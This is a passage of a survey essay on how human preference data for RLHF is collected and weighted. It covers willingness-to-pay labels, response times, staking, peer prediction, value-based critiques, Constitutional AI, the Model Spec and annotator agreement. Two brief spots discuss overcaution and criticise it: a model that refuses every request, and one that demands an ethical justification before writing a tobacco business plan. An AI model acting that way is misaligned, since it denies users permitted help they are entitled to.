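Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method trained only on such choices can always find the model a developer would like best. Their proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree with both judgments, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. They prefer different models, yet their datasets contain exactly the same choices. A training method given the same data must return the same model, so one developer does not get the model they prefer. Collecting more choices does not help, because the two datasets stay identical at any size.

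The theorem covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. If each developer compared the two models as a whole, a single pairwise choice would supply the missing information. The proof shows that a method must sometimes fail, but not how often. It also treats every choice as certain, whereas the Bradley–Terry model estimates strength from how often people choose each response.

Whitfill and Slocum reject that way of estimating strength because people may agree as widely about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice, and because most pairs in a dataset have only one recorded choice.

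### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators for a sum of money. After ranking two responses, the annotator entered the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money. Economists call this sum *willingness to pay* and use it to measure how much people value goods. Whitfill and Slocum prefer it to a rating scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a rating of 5 needn't mean five times as good as a rating of 1. (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, from 2026, an alternative for graded labels, estimates from the data how far apart grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" lie.)

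If w is the sum an annotator names, the reward model's loss becomes

loss = (r_chosen − r_rejected − w)²

The Bradley–Terry loss always pushes the two scores further apart. The new loss stops pushing when the gap reaches w, and pulls the scores back together if the gap grows larger. If all the scores in the medical example start equal, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes all three pairs apart equally hard, while the new loss pushes the medical pair apart 500 times as hard as either style pair. But an annotator who types an extra zero by mistake makes the push ten times as strong.

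As in DPO, a developer can skip the reward model by replacing each score r with β ln(π/π_ref). Whitfill and Slocum call this version cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). They proved that if the sums are accurate and cover every possible pair of responses, maximizing the average learned reward always finds the model the developer prefers.

Their dataset contains over 25,000 judgments of response pairs from Arena and from Anthropic's preference data. The five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for accuracy. They reported informally that naming a sum added roughly 6% to 10% to the time each comparison took. For part of the data, instead of naming a sum, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The researchers divided each annotator's numbers by their standard deviation, so that someone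 who named large amounts for everything wouldn't dominate.

The published examples look sensible. One annotator valued replacing a bare spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34. The better of two accurate answers about the nuclear family got only 0.13. On held-out data, a model trained with CDPO had score gaps closer to the annotators' sums than a DPO model did, with a 56% lower mean squared error. But this test favors CDPO, because only the CDPO model was trained to predict those sums.

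Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of the sums was more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But the model assumes a logistic distribution only for repeated judgments of the same pair, and these sums came from thousands of different pairs.

### What the sums added to training

The first experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model they preferred overall. Annotators chose between the responses to each prompt, named a sum for each choice, and then compared the models. DPO favored the model they preferred in 83% of 401 cases, and CDPO did so in 90%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO got 16. (Both counted as right when the annotator liked the models equally.)

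This is the most direct evidence that stated sums help, because the methods were judged against the annotators' own overall verdict. But it may overstate the benefit, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising. Also, an annotator who has just priced three improvements can reach an overall verdict by adding up the prices.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators. It picked the better response in each pair for DPO and supplied the exact score gap for CDPO. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method and scored the results with the same reward model. CDPO's average score was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large gaps. The result indicates how much perfect information about the strength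 of preferences could help, but people can't supply gaps that exact.

The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the annotators' real sums. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each trained model favored the annotator's preferred response.

| Held-out pairs | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
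| Weighted by importance, as rated by an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, CDPO did no better than DPO on the average pair, but it did better on pairs that mattered and was somewhat less accurate on style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, CDPO won 5.9% of the time and DPO won 3.8%. On tests of knowledge and truthfulness, the two scored within half a point of each other.

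Both models' accuracy was low, however. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so neither model had learned much about which response the annotators preferred. The results also depended heavily on β. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised CDPO's unweighted accuracy to 65%, compared with 50% for DPO. At 0.25, both models scored 34%. CDPO never scored below DPO on the overall or weighted measures, but the researchers report statistical significance only for the first experiment.

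### Sums that nobody pays

The annotators only stated what they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be better, but they cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues to support the view that stated and paid sums are not very different. Exaggeration would matter only if it were uneven, because multiplying all the scores by the same constant doesn't change which model scores best. For example, an annotator might overstate the sum for safety because it sounds responsible, but give an honest one for style.

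The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. This is plausible for a few dollars, but less so for a response that could prevent a poisoning, where the most a person would pay may depend on how much they have. Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation corrects for a rich annotator who names higher sums on every prompt, but not for a poor one whose budget limits the sums they name on the most important prompts.

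Five annotators are also too few to represent a population, and no two of them valued the same pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the researchers measured agreement of about 67%. The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, but the dataset pools five people's judgments, so a developer who uses it still has to decide whose sense of importance should count. Defenders of comparison would also object that numbers from different people are noisy.

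### How long a choice takes

People may reveal how strong their preference is without being asked for a number. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates this strength from how long each choice takes. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions between two options.

In this model, a person's leaning wanders at random while they decide, but drifts toward the option they like better. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in value between the options. The person chooses A when the leaning reaches a boundary at b, or B when it reaches −b. The chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale. The model also predicts that people choose faster when their preference is stronger.

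Suppose b is 1.5, and 60 people mildly prefer A (v = 1) while 40 strongly prefer B (v = −3). B is better on average, because its supporters would gain 120 units in total and A's would gain only 60. Yet about 57% of the choices go to A. A developer who saw only the choices couldn't distinguish this group from one in which everybody leaned slightly toward A. The developer could tell them apart using response times, since A's supporters take 1.36 units of time on average and B's take 0.50.

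Echenique and colleagues count each choice as positive or negative, multiply it by a weight that is large for fast choices and small for slow ones, and average the results. They proved that this estimate approaches the population's true average preference as the data grows, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. They also have to estimate the boundary b, which they do mostly from the fastest response times.

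In simulations, adding more data eventually stopped reducing the error of a Bradley–Terry estimate, while the error of the new estimate kept shrinking. The researchers also tested both estimates on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later, comparing the direction of each estimate with the average of the participants' individual preferences. With 5,000 choices, both were very close to this target, but the new estimate was slightly closer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998 compared with about 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry estimate.

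Nobody has tested the method on language-model training, since the standard preference datasets don't record response times. Echenique and colleagues assume that all annotators share one boundary, though they acknowledge that some may be more cautious than others. Careless clicking could do more damage, because someone who clicks at once without reading looks like a person with an extremely strong preference, and the fastest responses influence the result most.

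Response time can also reflect how obvious an improvement is rather than how much it matters. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check a drug dose. A method that treats fast choices as strong ones would then rank the spelling above the dose, the same mistake Whitfill and Slocum attribute to the Bradley–Terry model. Response times seem better suited to questions of taste, where people can feel the strength of a preference without looking anything up. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes the consistency of a person's attitude as a different sign of strength.

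### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues had found such pairs useful when existing reward models judged them. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, showed human annotators two prompts, each with one response, and asked which response answered its own prompt better. In one case, one response blamed a dog's scratching on dry skin and suggested a bath, while the other refused to give a chili recipe. Both had lost in ordinary comparisons, but the annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

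Annotators could usually compare responses to different prompts. When both responses had won their ordinary comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them 71% of the time. When a previous winner met a previous loser, they failed to prefer the winner in 48% of cases, so a win reveals little about a response's quality. On Reddit summaries, two annotators agreed 62% of the time across prompts and 69% within one prompt. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the figures were about 69% and 70%.

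For training, Bansal and colleagues used choices by ChatGPT instead. They changed DPO so that it could compare the joint probability of one prompt-response pair with that of another. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on an equal mix of ordinary and cross-prompt choices beat the reference summaries 71.9% of the time, 4.2 percentage points more than a model trained with standard DPO on the same number of ordinary choices. ChatGPT also judged these comparisons, so the results may partly reflect how well the models had learned what ChatGPT tends to choose.

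Choices between responses to different prompts put those responses on a shared scale of quality, but that scale doesn't measure how much it matters to improve each one. An excellent chili recipe ranks above a mediocre answer about a drug dose, even though improving the medical answer matters more. Only the gaps between responses to the same prompt affect which model is best.

To compare those gaps, a developer would have to give annotators another pairwise choice, asking which of two *improvements* they would rather have, such as correcting the dose or polishing a letter. Asking them to choose between one large improvement and several small ones would also begin to show how much larger it is, as in the medical example. Bansal and colleagues warn that some prompts are too different to compare sensibly, such as a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbor's Wi-Fi.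 Annotators might find it easier to choose between improvements than between responses in such cases, but the study didn't test this.

### Stakes and who settles them

An annotator who only has to name a sum can call everything important. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a fixed budget in future work. A *stake* goes further because the annotator commits points, money or reputation to a judgment and can lose them. With 100 points to divide among the three prompts in the medical example, an annotator would have to put most of them on the medical prompt to show that it mattered most. The risk of losing points would also give the annotator a reason to check the facts.

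Annotators' stakes can be used both to show how much a choice matters and to reward accuracy, but these purposes can conflict. Suppose annotators win as many points as they stake if a second annotator makes the same choice, and lose their stake otherwise. In a comparison of two letters, 95% of annotators prefer the one without a spelling mistake. In a comparison of two answers about a drug dose, 60% prefer the correct one. Each point staked on the majority's choice then earns an average of 0.90 points for the letter and 0.20 for the dose. An annotator who wanted to win points would stake everything on the letter, even if they thought the dose mattered more. The stake would then measure confidence that others will agree, not importance. A developer could avoid this by giving annotators one budget of points for importance and a separate, smaller stake that depends on accuracy.

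*Stake-Assured Human Feedback*, a scheme from the company Reppo, turns staked votes into preference data. People lock up the company's digital tokens for a chosen period to get voting power, which increases with the number of tokens and the length of the lock. They use this power to support or oppose submissions. A heavily backed vote may reflect a strong opinion or just the voter's wealth. Reppo's description includes no results from training a model. Nobody appears to have published a definition of "structured staking" as a training method, or an experiment comparing training on staked judgments with training on ordinary pairwise choices.

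Before anyone can lose a stake, somebody has to decide who was right. *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for having people check a model's reasoning step by step, shows how the penalty might work once that is known. A voter earns R for a correct vote. After an incorrect vote, they lose P with a probability that rises as their reputation falls. If ε is the voter's error rate and p is the probability of a penalty, the expected pay per vote is

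(1 − ε)R − εPp

In an example with R = 1 and P = 5, p ranges from 0.1 for a perfect reputation to 0.9 for the worst, and reputation depends on the voter's share of correct votes. A voter who is right 90% of the time has a p of 0.18 and earns 0.81 per vote on average, while one who flips a coin has a p of 0.5 and loses 0.75.

*TRUST* (2026) proposes a market for preference data with similar penalties for low-quality annotations. But unlike a step in a calculation, which is either right or wrong, two letters of condolence may suit different readers, so fining an annotator for preferring the less popular letter would punish honest disagreement.

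### Stating what would change one's mind

McCormick's design, called *epistemic leverage*, lets people set their own stakes. It is part of the Negation Game, an experiment in collective decision-making meant for discussions and for governing online organizations, not for training AI models.

A participant first stakes money on a position, then names a claim that would change their mind if true. They also stake money on their promise to change their mind, and their position gains extra influence in return. Other participants, called doubters, can bet that the participant would never back down. If the participant gives up the stake, the doubters lose their bets. If the participant refuses, the doubters collect money from the stake and reduce the extra influence. People who back down when they should can build a reputation for honesty, which brings them influence later.

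The *Epistemic Leverage Writeup* gives an example in which someone proposes a bridge over a river and promises to change their mind if it would leave trade across the river unchanged. People who think trade wouldn't change name a result from a month of free ferry trips that would change their minds. The disagreement raises money for the trial, and the vague argument about a bridge becomes a question about ferry traffic that people can answer by counting.

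This conversion is central to the design. Ethereum, a digital currency network, can automatically take stakes from participants who disagree with the consensus because they only have to answer simple questions, such as which message arrived first. If the questions were ambiguous, participants would vote for whatever they expected others to say, and anyone who could shift those expectations could manipulate the result.

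Even so, someone must eventually settle the concrete questions, and the *Epistemic Leverage Writeup* concedes that its designers haven't decided how. The mechanism is meant to draw attention to surprising claims by people whom others consider honest, and McCormick also says it doesn't try to estimate whether a proposal is true or good.

In a version adapted to response comparison, an annotator might stake points on the answer with the lower drug dose and promise to give them up if the official leaflet allows the higher one. A developer would learn the reason for the choice and could check it. A choice between two poems may not rest on a fact that can be checked. The process would also be slow, because it needs people to challenge the choice and time to look for evidence, so it would suit a few important disagreements better than hundreds of thousands of routine comparisons.

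### Paying for care and honesty

A developer can reward careful work without taking anyone's stake. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract that pays annotators a bonus on top of their basic pay if they do well on hidden test questions. These "golden questions" need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work. As candidates, the researchers picked the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the human choices more than 90% of the time.

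They then tested two kinds of hidden question on 90 annotators. One kind told the annotator which option to select, as many surveys do, and the other was golden questions. Annotators who got all the golden questions right did better on the remaining work than those who missed any, and this gap was larger than the one for the survey-style questions. Golden questions are therefore better at detecting careless annotators, but they use only easy pairs, so they can't show whether someone takes care over difficult ones.

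*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, since experts may disagree with an annotator for legitimate reasons. However, an annotator who always picks the longer response will also be very consistent.

The paper also compares two forms of payment. Because the company can't observe effort directly, it does worse than it would with perfect information. With n checked judgments, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) if the company pays a pass-or-fail bonus, and in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured quality. At these rates, going from 25 checks to 100 would make the loss about 2.4 times smaller with the bonus and 4 times smaller with steadily rising pay.

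When nobody knows the right answer, *peer prediction* pays annotators according to how well their answers correlate with those of their peers. If everyone always picks the response on the left, their answers agree but there is no correlation to reward. The method can still reward a shared shortcut, such as picking the longer response, because those answers do correlate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces such payment rules to work from 2004 and 2005, well before RLHF.

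Peer prediction usually guarantees only that honest answers get the highest *average* score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that this may not be enough when pay doesn't rise in proportion to the score. If annotators get a bonus for passing a threshold, they might make more money with answers that score lower on average but pass more often. The researchers therefore want honest answers to have the best chance of passing every threshold. They found that no existing method achieves this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are only two possible answers.

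Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan apply similar ideas directly to pairwise feedback for RLHF in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. They treat effort and truthfulness as separate decisions by the annotator, who might study both responses and then lie, or answer without reading them. They propose a payment method called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has the properties they want.

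Annotators may also lie because they care about the resulting model. Asking how strong their preferences are makes this easier, since an annotator who wants more influence can name a larger sum of money without having to pay it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes payment rules meant to remove the incentive to lie, often based on a method that charges people for the harm their reports do to others. It also studies training methods that give annotators less to gain by lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that protecting against lying can make the final policy worse.

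## The view that preferences are the wrong thing to learn

Some philosophers and AI researchers would object to training a model to satisfy annotators' preferences even if the annotators were careful and honest, and reported exactly how much they valued each improvement. People usually prefer a response for a reason, such as its honesty. These critics think a developer should teach the model about honesty and treat the preference as, at most, a clue.

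Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make this case at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They use *preferentism* to mean a group of assumptions common in AI research: that people act more or less as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, that a rational AI system should also maximize something, and that aligning such a system means satisfying one person's preferences or some total of everyone's. They cover many topics quickly and don't claim to offer a decisive argument for any single point.

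### The reasons behind a choice

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. "Thick" concepts such as beauty, humor and health also describe the thing being evaluated.

Suppose two annotators both pick the shorter of two answers about headache pills. One likes short answers, while the other noticed that the longer answer recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. The dataset records the same choice for both, but they would disagree about a later pair in which only the longer answer warns against the combination. A reward model could learn which reason matters if the dataset had enough pairs in which brevity and safety conflict. Without such pairs, it has little basis for extending the choice to new cases.

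In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen questioned inferring preferences from choices. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent, they may be following a moral code while still wanting the shorter sentence, but an observer who infers preferences from choices would conclude that they prefer silence.

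The instructions annotators follow are also a code. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when labeling training data, so an annotator who personally preferred the truthful response may have rejected it.

### Values without a common scale

A reward model has to put every response on one scale, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some values can't be compared that way. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say which option is better, yet not consider them equally good.

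Philosophers distinguish this situation from a tie by improving one option slightly. If the two options were exactly tied, another $100 a year in the richer country would make moving the better choice. If the person still can't decide, the options weren't tied. No pair of scores can represent this, because two equal scores become unequal as soon as one rises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments showing that people have such gaps in their preferences, and argue that these gaps aren't irrational.

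But annotators compare answers *about* emigrating, not the two lives. They may agree that the best answer sets out both sides and leaves the decision to the user, and a single score can represent that judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scores for limited tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework, where people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort or correctness against length. They worry more about an assistant that helps one person with everything over a long period. Scores learned from isolated questions don't show how that person would balance the different parts of a life, and the person's values may change over that time.

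### The standards of a good assistant

People can also prefer things they shouldn't get. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, most may answer yes. Their answers are good evidence about enjoyment, but they don't settle what the developer owes the writers. Likewise, if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their choices will probably cause harm. Standard decision theory doesn't help, since it covers how to satisfy preferences but not whether they are acceptable.

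Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with the norms of its social role, and have the people it affects negotiate those norms. A general-purpose chatbot's role is to be a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When the user faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without steering them toward one. It puts the user's deeper values ahead of a passing request, lets those values change, and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm a user who wants revenge, and refuse to help harm anyone directly.

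This proposal departs less from current practice than the paper's title suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge how well a response follows an instruction or avoids harm, rather than report what they want for themselves. These judgments already apply standards for how an assistant should behave. On this account, RLHF works by teaching a model an approximation of those standards, and researchers are wrong to say that it aligns a model with human preferences.

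Developers could therefore keep collecting comparisons, but they would have to decide which standard annotators are applying and why anyone should accept their verdict.

### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators that developers tend to conflate. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority* of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

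Suppose a user asks about the lyrics of a popular song, and one response quotes an offensive word in full while the other masks it. Of 100 annotators, 70 prefer the full quotation and 30 the masked one. What the developer should do next depends on the annotators' job.

| Annotators' job | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What to do about the 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which response fits company policy? | Ask the designers, and treat everyone who disagrees with them as mistaken, even if that is the 70 |
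| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, which response would do less harm? | Find out whether the 30 know something the 70 don't; otherwise, go with the majority |
| Give evidence about community standards | A representative sample | Which response would most people find less offensive? | Keep the split, because it is the finding |
| Exercise authority | A representative sample, randomly chosen | As a representative of the community, which response should the system give? | Normally follow the majority, even if the designers disagree |

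A majority is good evidence about a fact only if its members are likely to be right. If three annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time. So on questions of fact, Coyne would favor people with relevant experience, including those whom a response might hurt.

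The annotators' job also determines how to check their work. High agreement is reassuring if there is one right answer, whether the designers chose it or it is a matter of fact, but it is the wrong test if annotators represent a divided public. A company that dismisses annotators for disagreeing with its researchers can't also claim that the remaining ones speak for the community.

Coyne finds that existing projects mix these jobs. The InstructGPT paper says its researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, which makes their annotators extensions of the designers. But the researchers also asked candidate annotators which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, as if looking for independent evidence. Their instructions to annotators asked for responses that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that such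 instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, though nobody has tested this.

The confusion also obscures who is responsible. A company that attributes its model's behavior to experts or the public, but overrules them whenever it likes, appears to share blame that is still its own.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since it is their product. Evidence should settle whether a drug dose is correct, while whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy depends on who has the authority to decide. The developer must then decide how much weight each procedure gets in the final model, and Coyne admits that this raises the same question of which procedure to use.

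Authority is the hardest of the jobs to put into practice, because a company would have to accept decisions it dislikes. In jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne gives as an example, the developer still chooses which groups decide a case and in what proportions.

### Constitutional AI

Another approach is to write the standards down and have a model apply them. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its "constitution" is a short list of principles in ordinary language, and training has four steps:

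1. The model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.
2. It criticizes each answer in light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses to new prompts, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle.
4. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it to train the policy, as in ordinary RLHF.

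In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while the AI judge replaced them for harmlessness.

The method costs less than hiring people and makes the reasons behind the choices partly visible. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) objects that the principles are too vague. Several may apply to the same response, with no rule for choosing between them, and it is hard to trace a response back to the principle that shaped it.

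A variant called Collective Constitutional AI asks members of the public to propose and vote on principles, and favors principles with support across different groups. This makes the list of principles more representative but not more precise. Klingefjord and colleagues note that the results included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice," and that it isn't clear what value, if any, a person expresses by voting for either.

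### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy is a value in this sense, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

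Their method, *moral graph elicitation*, starts with a prompt, such as a parent asking how to handle disobedient children. A chatbot interviews each participant about what a good response should take into account, and the result is a "values card." For a prompt about a Christian girl considering an abortion, one participant's criteria included whether the response encourages her to make her own choice without imposing another agenda, and another's included whether it helps her find people with more wisdom and life experience. These criteria give a model more specific guidance than "freedom" or "tradition."

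Participants then see two cards and decide which value is wiser for that situation. Each answer becomes a link in the *moral graph*, from the less wise value to the wiser one. A model could look up the values that participants considered wisest in a similar situation and use them to respond.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, even though no one had labeled these people experts.

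That is encouraging for such divisive subjects, but participants approved of the process. The researchers left training a model on the graph for later work, so the trial can't show whether people would like its responses. The method also relies on pairwise comparison, since participants choose between two values for the same situation, though each option now states a reason.

### A published specification

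Since 2024, OpenAI has published a much longer description of intended behavior, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, on matters such as catastrophic risks. Neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override these rules. The Model Spec also sets defaults, which apply until a user or developer asks for something else. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which source takes priority.

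The Spec pairs some principles with short examples. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A response that provides the plan is acceptable, and one that first demands an ethical justification is a violation. An annotator comparing the two responses could make the same choice, but the Spec also states the principle of not judging the user that underlies it.

The Spec describes a target but doesn't specify how to reach it. OpenAI uses different training techniques for different kinds of behavior and tests its models on scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully comply. Training may lag behind the latest text or accidentally teach something else. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

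In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care with their work and the people it affects. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

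The new text comes close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of a good assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval." If a user wants to send an angry email they may later regret, the model can raise the point and help them think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what they would decide as a decision they have already made. An ordinary pairwise choice misses the later regret because it records only immediate approval.

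Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in practice. He criticizes its added examples because many have obvious answers and so teach little about cases where the five values conflict. He also contrasts the Spec, which he reads as a set of rules for action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

### Learning what people reject

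*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes keeping human feedback but asking people what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better. What makes a response better depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities that affect one another. The right amount of detail, for example, depends on how much the user already knows. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can fully specify what makes a response better, and sees this as one source of sycophancy. By contrast, people can check for an invented citation or a leaked password without deciding what the ideal response would be.

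Cheng also argues that prohibitions accumulate, unlike preferences, because each new prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted responses. With enough prohibitions, Cheng expects almost any response still permitted to be acceptable, because pretraining has already taught the model to write competently.

Cheng presents no new experiments but cites several earlier ones. In one, penalizing a model's wrong solutions to math problems, without rewarding its correct ones, worked as well as PPO. This shows that negative feedback can be enough when errors are easy to identify. It is weaker evidence about asking people what is wrong, since a program can check a math answer. Cheng also cites a method called KTO, but it learns from responses labeled desirable as well as those labeled undesirable.

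The claim about shrinking also has a gap. A model that refuses every request generates no malware, invents no citations and reveals no private data, so it satisfies all of those prohibitions but is useless. Adding "don't refuse reasonable requests" would exclude it, but what counts as reasonable again depends on context. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and would use prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. OpenAI's division between hard rules and adjustable defaults is roughly similar.

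### Who chooses the principles

Defenders of comparison can reply that written principles also raise the problem of whose judgment counts, because somebody has to choose them. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The company also collects public feedback, but this falls well short of the negotiation among everyone affected that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. OpenAI argues that even a more capable model can't determine through intelligence alone which ethical tradeoffs to make. If the public votes on the principles instead, the developer again needs a rule for combining people's choices.

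Somebody also has to interpret the principles. In Constitutional AI, the AI judge decides what "harmful" means in each case, having learned from its pretraining text how people use the word. Coyne therefore sees the method as a mixture in which designers impose their judgment through the principles and the model supplies evidence about what the words mean. The judge's verdicts are still pairwise choices, and the reward model trained on them still has to give every response one score.

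Written principles still have the advantage that outsiders can read them. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's rule about tobacco companies can quote it and argue for a different one. Nobody can do that with tens of thousands of separate choices, most of which have no stated reason.

But publishing a principle doesn't show that a model follows it. To find out, someone has to judge its responses, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a tactful answer was also honest. The developer then has to decide, as with the song lyrics, whether one reader made a mistake or the disagreement should count.

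## How consistent people's choices are

When two annotators choose differently between the same two responses, one of them may have been careless, the responses may have been about equally good, or the annotators may want different things. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and researchers can't tell which is right from a dataset with only one choice per pair. Consistency also matters to the dispute over whether to collect comparisons or ratings, because people who trust comparisons usually expect them to be more consistent than ratings.

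### How often two people agree

The agreement rate depends on whom researchers compare and how they treat ties. Some researchers leave out every pair that either person called a tie. Others count "tie" as a third answer, so two people disagree if one calls a tie and the other picks a response.

The table covers three early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic and several later studies. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people compare answers from Alpaca, a small open model. *MindTailor* (2026) cites figures from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which used chatbot answers. The three most recent rows come from *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), which used answers from six models; *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which used research ideas; and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which used persuasive arguments.

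| What people compared | Whose choices | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2020) | Two annotators | Left out | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, one subset | An annotator and a researcher | Left out | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, same subset | Two researchers | Left out | 73% |
| Replies to instructions (InstructGPT, 2022) | Two annotators who labeled training data | Could be marked | 73% |
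| Replies to instructions (InstructGPT, 2022) | Two annotators who did not | Could be marked | 77% |
| Chat replies (Anthropic, 2022) | An annotator and a researcher | Not kept in the data | 63% |
| Alpaca answers (2023) | One annotator and the majority of three others | Half credit | 63% |
| Chatbot answers (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) | Two people | Third answer | 63% |
| Chatbot answers (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) | Two people | Left out | 81% |
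| Answers from six models (2026) | Two annotators | Third answer | 56% |
| Research ideas (2026) | Two annotators | Third answer | 44% |
| Persuasive arguments (2026) | Two annotators | No tie option | 56% |

Whitfill and Slocum's 2025 figure of about 67% falls in the middle of this range.

Expertise and screening don't explain much of the variation. OpenAI's researchers wrote the summarization guidelines, yet they agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with the annotators. The InstructGPT annotators who labeled no training data also took no screening test, yet they agreed with one another more often than those who had passed it. The difficulty of the comparison matters more. In the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest.

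### What 73% agreement means

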